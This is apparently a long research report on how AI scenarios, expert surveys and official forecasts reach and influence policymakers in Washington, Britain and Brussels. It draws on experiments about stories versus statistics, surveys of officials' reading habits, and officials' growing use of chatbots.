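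"AI researchers give a 5% chance of extinction" accurately reports one median, but it leaves out the results for other wordings of the question, the spread of opinion and the majority's optimism. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, while many others gave a very low one. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

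Harari and his co-authors also turned the number into a one-sentence story by asking readers to imagine themselves on the plane. In a passage that short, the statistic and the story are hard to separate. Counting every article that gave the figure would also overstate the survey's reach, since many readers learned nothing else about the survey.

### Rival explanations

Story form is a weaker explanation for the gap than the fame of *AI 2027* suggests. Shumer's essay, which has by far the most views, has no dated plot. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has one, but it stayed within a small community for years. However, people are more likely to mention the source by name when they repeat a story than when they repeat a statistic. Many people who repeat the 47% have never heard of Frey and Osborne. A successful scenario can therefore bring recognition to the whole work, whereas people may repeat a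 number without reading the report it came from.

A short summary matters more than a short work. *AI 2027* and Citrini's memo are long, but the most startling part of each fits in a sentence. Thezvi expected most people who came across *AI 2040* not to read it and to reduce it to a few points, starting with slowing AI down and making a deal with China. Axios summarized it as "slow everything down." That resembles many other policy proposals, so people had less reason to repeat it than to repeat the claim that AI might kill almost everyone by 2030.

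A striking number helps with this kind of compression, and seems to spread when it makes a threat easy to state. Citrini gave exact figures for unemployment and share prices, and *AI 2027* has a year in its title. But a number alone doesn't seem to be enough, since *AI 2040* also has a year in its title and sober reports are full of numbers that don't get repeated.

Publicity can explain how a work gets its first readers, but it explains less of what happens afterwards. The *AI 2027* team had a famous blogger and gave many interviews, and Citrini had its newsletter. Most people who write official reports don't spend weeks on podcasts, so some of the gap probably comes from publicity rather than form. But *AI 2040* also had plenty of publicity. Epoch AI reports that it more than doubled its reach in 2025 with over a hundred publications, but none of them became as famous as *AI 2027*.

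Alarm could explain more of the cases. The three most famous narratives and three of the four widely spread statistics all describe a threat, while "AI as Normal Technology", *AI 2040* and Citadel's reply are calmer. Chilson and Frazier wrote that "messages of fear spread quickly", but gave no data. METR's chart is an exception, because the trend it shows can excite people as easily as frighten them. There must also be many alarming essays about AI that almost nobody has read, and choosing famous examples leaves them out, just as it leaves out unsuccessful scenarios.

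Relevance to jobs and money best explains why Shumer and Citrini did so well on X. Both wrote about threats that could affect office workers or investors within a few years. The figures from Frey and Osborne and from Goldman Sachs are also about jobs, but over a longer period. Relevance explains less about the extinction figure or *AI 2027*, whose most dramatic events don't depend on the reader's occupation. The works about employment are nearly always both alarming and relevant, so separating the two effects would take an experiment that changes how frightening a text is while keeping its subject the same.

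## Experiments on stories, statistics and attention

Stories seem to do more to help people remember information than to persuade them. In the main experiment on this question, statistics changed people's beliefs slightly more than stories at first, but much less a day later. Headlines with negative wording get more clicks, but the increase is far too small to explain the gap in readership between the famous scenarios and official reports. When researchers tested policy briefs on officials, stories had no consistent advantage, and in one trial they made the case for action less convincing.

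### Clicking

Upworthy, a website known for viral stories, tested its headlines by showing visitors different versions at random. Each test kept the story the same and changed the wording, so the effect of tone can be separated from the effect of subject. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, run between January 2013 and April 2015. They covered 53,699 headlines, which were displayed over 205 million times and clicked about 2.8 million times.

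Each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate of an average headline by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word would add about 320 clicks to the 13,900 expected from a million displays.

Words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, which the researchers had not expected. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. The result for fear somewhat weakens the idea that people opened *AI 2027* because it was frightening. But sharing is public, unlike clicking, and Robertson and colleagues point out that earlier studies linked fear and anger to sharing. Shumer's essay and Citrini's memo spread largely through sharing on X, so fear could still have helped them. The effect of negative words was strongest in headlines about government and the economy,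 which are close to Citrini's subject.

Whole headlines affected clicks much more than single words did. In one of the paper's examples, readers clicked on one headline in 0.92% of displays and on another for the same story in 0.21%. In the three other examples, the best headline's click rate was about 1.6 or 1.7 times the worst's. Some of this is chance, since the average headline had only about 3,800 displays, but a better headline can probably raise clicks by half or more without any change to the work itself. Official reports may be losing readers by using titles like "AI Scenarios 2030".

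Upworthy's headlines also got fewer clicks over the years, and this decline was much larger than the effect of any one word. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the style worked best when it was new. But the experiments didn't randomise when headlines ran, so changes in Upworthy's audience could also explain the decline.

Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive of these tests, reported that a caching problem had probably disrupted random assignment in 22% of them. Robertson's team repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. Another team compared 24,333 pairs of headlines from the archive and also found that negative words raised clicks, but this isn't an independent replication because both teams used the same archive. The words "I", "she" and "they" also raised clicks, while "we" lowered them. Headlines about particular people may therefore have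 an advantage, but this is only indirect evidence that stories do.

Clicks can also come from people who leave at once. According to *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019), Facebook measured how long users spent reading each story, and from November 2013 it gave less prominence to stories that people quickly abandoned. Upworthy's business then collapsed. A headline that people regret clicking can therefore eventually reduce a work's reach.

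### Believing and remembering

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2022), Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann questioned 985 people online about three imaginary products. For each product, participants guessed the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. Before they saw any evidence, the best guess was 50%.

For one product, they then saw a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another, they saw a single review with a story of six or seven sentences, such as one about a customer called Justin who got stale fish and a rude waiter. They saw no evidence about the third product. Everyone guessed immediately and again a day later, and more accurate guesses gave them a better chance of winning $30.

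| | Story | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in belief, immediately | 18.3 percentage points | 20.6 percentage points |
| Average change in belief, a day later | 12.3 percentage points | 5.6 percentage points |
| Participants who remembered what type of evidence they saw and whether it was positive | 61% | 27% |

Within a day, the statistic's effect on beliefs faded by 73% and the story's by about a third. The journal version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports nearly the same figures. Only 7% of participants could repeat the statistic correctly, while 45% mentioned details of the story unprompted.

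Participants understood the statistics and initially changed their minds by almost as much as the evidence justified, so the later gap came from forgetting. A survey of AI researchers that convinces a reader on Monday may have lost most of its effect by Tuesday. But an official who decides during the briefing, with the figures at hand, has much less need to remember them.

Graeber and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to interference, in which similar memories make each other harder to recall. Sets of review scores look alike, but the story of Justin and his sushi is distinctive. The gap grew when the researchers increased the number of products from one to three and then to six. Emotion seems to matter less. Participants remembered 49% of the stories with neutral details and 61% of those whose details were all positive or all negative, compared with 27% for statistics.

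If interference works the same way for AI forecasts, they are at a particular disadvantage, because someone who follows the field sees many percentages and median dates, most of them about similar milestones. Stories can also interfere with each other, and their effects on beliefs faded faster when the researchers made the stories more alike. Each new scenario about a race between American and Chinese AI companies may therefore be less memorable than *AI 2027* was.

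The effect of statistics also lasted longer when participants imagined a typical review to go with them, even though they made up the details. Imagining the review did not change their immediate guesses. Forecasters could probably get some of the same benefit by adding a short example to each important number, without writing a whole scenario. The comparison of AI risk to boarding a dangerous plane gave the extinction figure an example of this kind.

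### When readers know that a story is irrelevant

A story can affect beliefs even when people know it contains no relevant evidence. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to judge imaginary companies. Participants saw one analyst's recommendation, either alone or with a short story that supported it. For half of the companies, they then learned that the recommendation had been about a different company, so they should have gone back to their original guess.

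Participants mostly disregarded an irrelevant recommendation when they had seen it without a story, though it still moved their guesses by about 1 percentage point. With a story, the effect was 4.2 points. About a third of the extra effect of stories appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them. Participants were also more confident after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant recommendation, even though their guesses were further from the right answer.

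The extra effect persisted when the researchers told participants in advance that the information was irrelevant. This warning is the closest match in these experiments to the disclaimers in AI scenarios. A reader who accepts Citrini's disclaimer might still finish the memo expecting somewhat higher unemployment. The comparison isn't exact, because a scenario can contain good arguments about the real world, while the information in the experiment was useless by design.

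The effect was also small and depended on tone. The extra effect disappeared when Musolff and colleagues replaced the stories with more neutral ones. The British government's drier *AI Scenarios 2030* may therefore have less of this influence than *AI 2027*. That could be an advantage for a body that wants officials to consider several futures without believing in any one of them.

### Policy briefs for officials

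Most participants in experiments on stories are members of the public. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*, a systematic review, screened more than 10,000 records and found only six completed randomised trials of research summaries for health officials.

A 2011 trial by Ross Brownson and colleagues tested four briefs about breast cancer screening on American state legislators, legislative staff and senior administrators. Each person received one brief by email, which focused on either data or a story and used either state or local figures. Legislators found the data-focused brief with state figures most useful, while staff preferred the story-focused one with state figures. A format that suits the person who prepares a briefing may therefore not suit the person who votes. The trial measured what people said they would do with the brief,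 so it doesn't show whether anyone used it.

In a similar later trial, members of the same research group gave each of 331 American mayors, councillors and other elected local officials one of four briefs on how zoning rules could reduce obesity (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024, *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*). The usual brief gave the evidence in plain language. The narrative brief followed characters in two kinds of neighbourhood, one with only single-family homes and one with mixed uses. The third presented the risks with easily understood figures and graphics, and the fourth combined those with the stories.

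| Brief | Held my attention | Affected me emotionally | Gave a strong reason to act | Likely to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 73% | 26% | 59% | 43% |
| Risk figures | 80% | 28% | 52% | 47% |
| Narrative | 72% | 39% | 32% | 37% |
| Narrative and risk figures | 72% | 36% | 42% | 40% |

Only the differences in the "strong reason" column were statistically significant. Officials rated seven qualities, which increases the risk of a fluke, but this result remains significant after a standard correction for seven tests. The narrative brief may have moved more people emotionally, though that difference could be due to chance. It did not hold their attention any better than the usual brief.

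The trial is too small to show whether stories affect use. According to Dodson and colleagues, the odds that an official expected to use the narrative brief could plausibly have been anywhere from two-thirds lower to about a quarter higher than for the usual brief. Only about 4% of invited officials finished the survey, and those who did may be unusually interested in research. The story was also about zoning, and it may be harder to write a compelling story about parking and pavements than about an AI takeover.

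For local officials, relevance to their own area may matter more than format. Those who said local data were important in choosing what to work on had about seven times the odds of expecting to use the brief, whichever version they saw. Dodson and colleagues did not assign this preference at random, so it may simply identify people who like evidence. A larger email trial with state legislators, *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, did randomise the content and reports that local economic evidence increased legislators' engagement with its materials, but only among Democrats.

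Famous AI scenarios and global surveys both lack this kind of local detail. *Europe 2031* comes closer to providing it for European officials. A national report could use the same forecasts to estimate effects on one country's jobs or power grid.

### Numbers and decisions

Numbers can change how officials allocate money. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) studied 400 people at development bank workshops and offices. Of these, 21% were policymakers, and the rest were researchers and practitioners such as World Bank staff. In one part of the experiment, 308 people saw real results from aid programmes and divided a sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research. They knew that Vivalt and Coville would carry out the choices of one randomly picked participant.

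Vivalt and Coville varied which results on cash transfers each person saw. Those who saw estimates one percentage point higher gave 7.1 percentage points more of the money to cash transfers. Those who saw less precise results, with wider confidence intervals, gave 8.4 points less. The experiment shows that a few figures can affect a real decision within minutes, but it can't show that numbers work better than stories, because nobody saw a story.

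People used the figures less well when they had to state their beliefs. In another part of the experiment, participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw an invented result two points above or below their estimate, and then revised it. Vivalt and Coville measured how far each person moved, from 0 for no change to 1 for fully adopting the new result. In one analysis, people moved about 0.17 further after good news than after bad news. In a stricter analysis that left out odd responses, the difference was less than 0.08 and could have been due to chance.

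Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the confidence intervals, although this was significant in only one of three analyses. Vivalt and Coville simulated how both biases would distort beliefs after six studies. The typical participant would expect an effect of 4.5 points, while an unbiased person with the same starting beliefs would expect 4.1. The participant's range of likely values would also be 31% too narrow.

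This second bias could be a serious problem for AI forecasts, because the uncertainty is often the main finding. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the date for a 10% chance of machines that can do every task is twenty years earlier than the date for a 50% chance. An official who neglects the spread will remember at most one of those dates. Vivalt and Coville found that people took better account of precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals, but following that approach would be risky for an expert survey, because adding respondents makes the average opinion more precise without making the experts any better at predicting the future.

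Officials seem to value large samples. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors and other officials were willing to pay for the results of policy evaluations, changed their beliefs after learning the results, and valued larger studies more. In a separate experiment, telling mayors about research on reminder letters for taxpayers raised the share of municipalities that used such letters by 10 percentage points. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials also preferred larger studies, and studies from places like their own.

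The Brazilian result is the strongest evidence here that research can change policy, because the outcome was something governments did. But reminder letters are cheap and easy to send, and the researchers supplied templates. A forecast of when AI might automate most work doesn't include a policy to adopt. *AI 2040* does recommend one, but slowing AI development across two rival countries is far harder than sending reminder letters.

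### Messages about AI and other distant risks

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested stories about possible futures, which are closer to the subject of superintelligence than product reviews or aid programmes are. Some participants wrote about their own lives in an imagined future, with an AI system suggesting continuations as they typed. Others read a short description of the scenario or wrote about something unrelated.

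The effect on policy attitudes depended heavily on the subject. On satellite cybersecurity, people who had written personal stories scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than those who had read the description. If attitudes followed a bell curve, the average story writer would score higher than about 70% of the readers. On science funding, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, and the difference between story writers and people who had done unrelated writing was not statistically significant.

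This suggests that imagining a future in personal detail can change attitudes towards some policies. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reading somebody else's scenario, because participants helped write these stories and appeared in them. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the AI mostly supplied concrete details, while the participants added emotion and a first-person view. Shumer's essay urged readers to think about their own jobs, which may help them imagine the future in personal terms. *AI 2027* mostly follows a fictional company and two governments, so readers must make more of the connection to their own lives themselves.

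*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey on AI risk at a public event at Harvard University. Among 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

There was no comparison group, so the rise could partly reflect what people thought the organisers wanted to hear. The audience's estimate of the risk before the event is more informative. It was already about 50%, compared with a median of 5% in the survey by Grace and colleagues. The questions differed, but a tenfold gap suggests that the event mainly attracted people who were already worried. Many people who chose to read *AI 2027* may also have been worried already.

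### How far the results apply to long scenarios

The stories in the memory experiment took a typical participant 42 seconds to read, far less than *AI 2027* takes. A longer story can include more memorable details, but also more details that can interfere with one another. The difference in length matters less for many visitors to the scenario's website, because most visits were too short for a full reading. These visitors also read only a short text, and may have left before anything dramatic happened.

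A bigger difficulty is that people in the experiments did not choose what to read. The researchers isolated a story's effect by deciding who would see it and paying people for their attention. In ordinary life, format also influences who starts reading. A scenario could change each reader's mind less than a survey does and still have more influence overall, because more people open it. The opposite could be true in a ministry, where staff may have to read an official report but would have to find time for a scenario.

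Researchers could test this by emailing several hundred legislative staff either a scenario or a forecast, written by the same team with the same dates and degree of alarm. They could record who opened the text, ask staff about their beliefs that day and a month later, and then offer everyone a briefing on AI. Requests for the briefing would be a better sign that the text had influenced their work than promises to use what they had read.

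## What policymakers say they read

No published survey seems to cover whether policymakers have read *AI 2027*, the *International AI Safety Report* or any other named AI scenario or forecast. Existing surveys cover types of source, such as social media, newspapers and think tanks. People in Washington often call social media influential, but they trust official research and established newspapers much more. If they treat works about AI similarly, many have probably heard of the famous scenarios but would rely more on an official report, provided it reached them. Chatbots complicate this because officials can use them to summarise either kind of work without opening the original.

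### Influence and trust in Washington

The 2026 We Ask DC survey shows low trust in social media most clearly. DCI, a public affairs firm, and Victory Phones, a polling company, surveyed 400 people from a list of more than 20,000 policymakers, political professionals, advocates and issue experts. According to The Center Square, 53% said social media had overtaken traditional media in influence on politics and policy, while 18% said traditional media still had more. Three-quarters used social media regularly, but only 9% trusted it most.

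The contrast between 53% and 9% is less stark than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. Respondents who called social media influential may have been thinking of its effect on other people. Someone who trusts social media a fair amount, but a newspaper slightly more, would not be among the 9%. Half of the respondents said podcasts rival or exceed traditional media in influence, so *AI 2027* may have benefited from its authors' many podcast interviews.

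An older survey used more precise questions. For the Public Affairs Council's *Surround Sound* (2019), the polling company Morning Consult questioned 87 congressional staff and 86 federal employees online in March 2019. The congressional staff rated how much 13 types of communication influence "the legislative position held by a member of Congress or a Senator". Reports from prominent think tanks scored 81%, nearly as high as constituents' visits to Washington (83%). Social media posts from constituents scored lowest, at 57%.

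Both groups also said which sources of policy information they trusted. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, scored highest (90%), followed by the Congressional Research Service, which answers lawmakers' questions (88%), and federal agencies (86%). Think tanks scored 79%, lobbyists 61%, and online sources not connected to the news media 55%.

Think tanks did well on both influence and trust, while social media did relatively badly on influence, unlike in 2026. Attitudes may have changed in seven years, but the questions also differed, and a post from a constituent is not much like a viral essay by the head of an AI company. The list of 13 also left out official research, so the survey can't show whether the most trusted sources were the most influential. Only 87 congressional staff responded, so the margin of error for their answers is about 10 percentage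 points.

Officials may use different sources at different stages of their work. National Journal's *Washington in the Information Age* (2017) asked 1,190 Washington insiders which sources they used when preparing for a critical vote.

| Source | To get up to speed quickly | To form an opinion | To influence others |
|---|---|---|---|
| News publications and websites | 71% | 60% | 45% |
| Research reports and white papers | 33% | 62% | 42% |
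| Infographics | 25% | 23% | 35% |
| Social media | 25% | 13% | 38% |

Respondents used research reports almost twice as much to form an opinion as to catch up, and social media half as much. They used social media three times as much to persuade somebody else as to form an opinion. Among Capitol Hill respondents, 69% said getting information on social media was an important part of their daily work, but only 24% said it regularly influenced their policy decisions.

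Avoq, another public affairs firm, surveyed 200 insiders, half of them Republicans and half Democrats. PR Daily's *By the Numbers* reports that 62% said other policy influencers had a very or somewhat big influence on policy decisions, compared with 59% for national journalists and 58% for Google searches. These were the leading influences, and with 200 respondents, the small gaps between them could easily be due to chance.

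### What this would predict for AI scenarios and reports

If the 2017 pattern still holds, a viral scenario is most useful to policymakers who want to know what people are talking about or need a vivid example to persuade a colleague. Official reports and expert surveys are more useful when policymakers are deciding what to believe. A scenario could therefore come up often in meetings and speeches without having convinced many of the people who mention it.

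The prediction depends on how officials classify each work. Shumer's essay became famous as a post on X, so low trust in social media probably hurts it most. *AI 2027* is a research group's website, which an official might class with think tank reports, or as news if they heard about it from a New York Times columnist. Citrini's memo also spread on social media, but the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times both covered it, so many officials could have first read about it in a newspaper they trust.

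High trust in official American sources may also not extend to every official report on AI. The 2019 survey asked about American agencies, not international panels or British government offices. An American staffer who trusts CRS might never have heard of the *International AI Safety Report*, and would have no particular reason to trust it until a colleague or CRS recommended it.

However, the experiment by Musolff and colleagues suggests that an official could sincerely tell a pollster that they don't trust viral essays and still be influenced by one.

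Officials' use of X also matters, because Shumer and Citrini got most of their recorded views there. In Avoq's survey, 38% of insiders used X several times a day, down from 55% a year earlier. Capitol Communicator's *New survey shows significant decline*, which dates the survey to 2024, reports that LinkedIn had become more popular, with 74% using it at least daily. X use fell mostly among Democrats, 82% of whom said they used it less since Elon Musk bought it, compared with 19% of Republicans.

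Avoq's *2026 Media Habits Report* describes a similar split. Democratic insiders read a lot of news sites, Republicans prefer newsletters, and supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement favour X and search. A scenario that goes viral on X may therefore reach MAGA insiders directly, while Democrats are more likely to learn about it from an article. Two officials could both say they know about the scenario when one saw the text and the other saw a journalist's criticism of it.

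### Britain and Brussels

British MPs also get much of their news from social media. YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 105 MPs for the consultancy 5654 & Company and the advertising agency MessageSpace. Tobitt (2026), in *Social media overtakes newsbrands as primary news source for UK MPs*, reports that 83% named social media as their "primary source", up from 61% in early 2025. But 77% cited news websites, so many MPs must have named more than one "primary source".

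MPs could still plausibly learn about the scenarios from newspapers. Almost all of the MPs (96%) visited a newspaper website at least once a week. The Guardian reached 67% of them and the Financial Times 45%, and both covered Citrini's memo. An MP who never uses X could therefore easily have heard of the memo, although these figures don't show that those MPs saw the articles. X was not among MPs' three most used social platforms, which were WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram.

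British officials also use search engines. The Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR) commissioned a survey of 132 policymakers on where they look for evidence, and CIPR's *Search engines most used sources of information for policy makers* reports that they mostly used search engines and traditional media. An official who searches for "when will AI replace jobs" without a particular work in mind might find a scenario, a survey or a news article about either.

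For Burson's *EU Media Poll 2023* (2023), the polling company Savanta interviewed 20 members of the European Parliament, 60 staff of EU institutions and 90 "opinion formers" between April and July 2023. Respondents rated professional colleagues and personal contacts as the most influential sources. Think tanks scored 62% and social media channels 43%. Social media influencers rose by 16 points in a year, to 46%.

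Burson's published results rank influence but not trust, so they don't show whether the Washington pattern holds in Brussels. They suggest that a colleague's recommendation could matter more than a scenario's fame. *Europe 2031*, whose authors include think-tankers, may benefit from such recommendations in a way its visitor numbers wouldn't show. Burson has since presented a 2025 edition of the poll in Brussels, but the results don't seem to be public.

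### How well informed officials feel about AI

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. Across the two surveys, 52% said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position, and 30% said they would.

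These officials may have had little reason to read about AI. Only 30% thought their local government was likely to have to make AI-related policies in the next few years, while 57% thought it unlikely. The survey also predates much of the current public debate about AI, so local officials may feel better informed now, though some may feel further behind because AI has advanced so much since 2023.

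The surveys also show that officials were growing more worried before any of the famous scenarios came out. In 2022, 35% expected AI's overall effects up to 2100 to be negative, and in 2023, 55% did. Hatz and her colleagues can't be sure of the cause, but ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and *AI 2027* came out two years later. So an official who is pessimistic about AI today may not have got that view from a scenario.

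In May 2023, YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Of these MPs, 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, and 44% were optimistic about it.

Federal staff have some of the same difficulties in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Samuel Hammond is an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff in AI policy. He said staff increasingly come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, and briefings by AI companies now fill part of the gap. Congress can also get advice from a newer technology team of more than 100 people at the Government Accountability Office, which staff trusted highly in 2019.

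A staffer with such a vague task could find *AI 2027* useful because it explains a possible future from the beginning, but the AI Index or a company's briefing might meet the same need. Officials' low confidence about AI suggests that they would welcome an introduction, but it doesn't show which kind they choose. It is also a poor measure of what they know, since those who understand AI best may be the most aware of the gaps in their knowledge.

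### When a chatbot does the reading

In a survey by the consulting firm Penta Group, 27% of 2,060 policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies said AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Penta shared the results with Axios, whose article *AI use surges among policymakers* describes this as on par with experts and web searches, so presumably only about a quarter named each of those.

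The article does not give the exact question. Some respondents may have meant a long conversation with a chatbot, and others the AI summary at the top of a search page. About six in ten used AI at least once a day, and 42% used it for background research on policies and issues. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69% to 57%) and to find it helpful in shaping their perspectives (30% to 23%).

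Daily use is probably less common among government workers in general. Smart Cities Dive reports that 21% of public-sector employees in a late-2025 Gallup survey used AI daily or several times a week. Many of them do less writing and research at work than the people Penta surveyed, so both figures could be right.

Some evidence of AI use doesn't depend on what officials tell pollsters. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looked for traces of AI-assisted writing in ten sources of government documents. In 2021 there were almost none, but by 2026 four of the ten had statistically significant signs of it. Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University estimated that AI had helped produce nearly 10% of the motions in the Swedish Parliament's 2025–2026 session. Both studies concern writing, though, and an official can use a chatbot to polish a text without asking it for information.

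The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) gives examples of both uses. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives. While working on a housing bill, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying family homes. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write the questions. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and staff now use about half of them.

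Chatbots make it harder to count the audience of a scenario or forecast. If a staffer asks Claude to summarise *AI 2027* and emails the summary to five colleagues, six people now know something about the plot, but the scenario's website may not have recorded a visit. The chatbot may have answered from its training data without opening the site, or it may have fetched the page and an analytics tool may have filtered out the visit as automated traffic.

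A staffer who asks a chatbot when AI could replace office workers might not know which works the answer came from, because the chatbot could combine the survey by Grace and colleagues, an Epoch AI trend and a scenario in one paragraph. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, warns that people increasingly receive automated summaries and no longer weigh sources themselves. An official who gets such an answer has used a forecast but couldn't name it when surveyed about their reading.

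This could help the sober works, because a chatbot can find one number in a 200-page report in seconds, and a dull title matters less when a chatbot does the searching. It could also help the scenarios, because people discuss them so widely online that a model's training data may cover them better. There seems to be no published test of which works chatbots mention when asked about the future of AI. Researchers could run one cheaply by asking the chatbots that Congress has approved the same fifty questions and recording every work they name or paraphrase.

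A summary can also be wrong. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that CRS tested six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that fewer than 3% of the summaries met CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. A summary could fail for being badly organised, so the share with factual errors may be lower than 97%. Models also improved a great deal during those two years, so the newest ones would probably do better. But forecasts are easy to distort in a summary. An accurate summary of the AI researchers' survey would still mislead if it reported the year 2047 and left out 2116.

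Officials seem to use chatbots more than they trust them. In the We Ask DC survey, 67% of respondents' organisations used AI tools, but only 4% of respondents had high confidence in the accuracy of AI-generated news and policy information. Tuberville told The Washington Post that talking to ChatGPT was like talking to an expert, but that "you don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct".

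Karen Donfried, the director of CRS, told a House committee that chatbots may give "the fastest answer" but that CRS will give "the answer you can trust", Legis1 reports. CRS competes with chatbots for staffers' questions, and she was also asking for $1.6 million a year for better AI models and staff to run them. She advised members to "go to CRS first", according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*.

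### Who runs the surveys and who answers them

Many of these surveys come from firms that sell advice on how to influence policymakers. MessageSpace, for example, sells political advertising, and its *Influence & Information* (2026) highlights that 77% of MPs remember seeing political or societal advertising in the past six months. The firms have reasons to want accurate data, since their clients pay for it. But they also choose the questions and which answers to publicise, and they benefit if the results suggest that reaching officials is complicated. Avoq's headline for its 2026 release says that 96% of insiders use AI daily, but the text says only that they use it "personally or professionally".

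The word "insider" also covers many people who don't work in government.

| Survey | Year | Respondents | Share in government or a legislature | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington in the Information Age | 2017 | 1,190 | 47% | National Journal |
| Surround Sound | 2019 | 173 | 100% | Public Affairs Council |
| EU Media Poll | 2023 | 170 | 47% | Burson |
| Avoq | 2024 | 200 | Not stated | PR Daily |
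| We Ask DC | 2026 | 400 | Not stated | The Center Square |
| Penta Group | 2026 | 2,060 | 100% | Axios |
| YouGov survey of MPs | 2026 | 105 | 100% | Tobitt |

Only 154 of National Journal's respondents, or 13%, worked on Capitol Hill. More than half worked in the private sector, many of them as lobbyists or consultants, so the table of sources for "a critical vote" partly shows how people prepare to lobby. If lobbyists pay more attention to viral works than officials do, surveys that combine the two groups will overstate officials' exposure to such works.

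Respondents may also overstate how much they rely on research reports and understate how much they pick up from social media. In the same survey, 94% were confident that they could recognise a fabricated news story, but only 17% were confident that others could. This tendency to rate themselves above others could explain part of the difference between "influential" and "trusted" sources, because questions about influence often concern other people while questions about trust concern the respondent.

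### Questions that would give a direct answer

A survey could measure officials' reading of AI scenarios and forecasts with a few questions about named works. It should show respondents a list of about ten titles, including scenarios, expert surveys and official reports, and then ask:

1. Which of these have you heard of?
2. How did you come across each one: the original, a news article, a podcast or video, a colleague, or a chatbot?
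3. How much of the original have you read: none, a summary, about half, or nearly all?
4. Have you used it in a memo, speech, hearing or decision in the past year? If so, how?

Two of the titles in the survey should be invented. If 20% of respondents say they have read *AI 2027* and 6% say they have read a report that doesn't exist, the true figure for *AI 2027* is probably closer to 14%. A factual question about each work, such as whether it recommends a policy, would help to separate people who have read it from people who know only the title.

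The survey would have to be large. If 5% of congressional staff had read a report, a sample of 87 would probably include only about four of them, too few to show how they used it. A sample the size of Penta's would include about 100. Adding these questions to next year's Penta survey would be much more useful than running another small poll, especially if Penta published separate results for elected members, their staff and agency officials.

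## What officials have done with scenarios and forecasts

Senior officials have publicly discussed narrative scenarios about AI. The US vice president said he had read *AI 2027*, and a White House economist rejected Citrini's memo within two days of its release. Neither reaction led to any known change in policy. Governments have also commissioned and paid for more sober work. They clearly want the kind of information that Epoch AI and the *International AI Safety Report* provide, but little public evidence shows how they have used it.

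### The vice president and *AI 2027*

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance on his podcast, where Kokotajlo had been the previous guest. Vance had not listened to Kokotajlo's episode, but according to a machine-made transcript, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, he said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

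This is the clearest public statement by a senior official about reading any of these works. Vance brought up his reading himself when Douthat asked about the dangers of AI. But he did not name the scenario, describe its plot or say how much he had read. "The paper" could mean the website, the 71-page PDF or a summary by his staff. By July 2026 Axios was reporting without qualification that Vance had read *AI 2027*.

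His worries only partly matched the scenario. He talked most about chatbots that might leave teenagers less interested in dating and, eventually, marriage. He also imagined a world without cybersecurity, in which nobody's bank account is safe. He was optimistic about jobs and expected AI to make truck drivers' work safer and better paid rather than replace them.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". Fear of losing to China also discourages the company in *AI 2027* from slowing down. But American officials worried about a technology race with China long before the scenario came out, so Vance could have given the same answer without reading it. Vance hoped Pope Leo would provide the moral leadership on AI that he thought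 the American government was not equipped to offer.

Vance did sound more worried in the interview than he had three months earlier, when he told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). *AI 2027* came out in between, but the difference could have other explanations. A prepared speech to an international audience is very different from a long conversation, and Vance had discussed AI with the Pope on the day of the interview. In August 2025 he still doubted that AI would destroy jobs on a large scale, and called trade and immigration bigger threats (NTD, *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone’s Job*, 2025).

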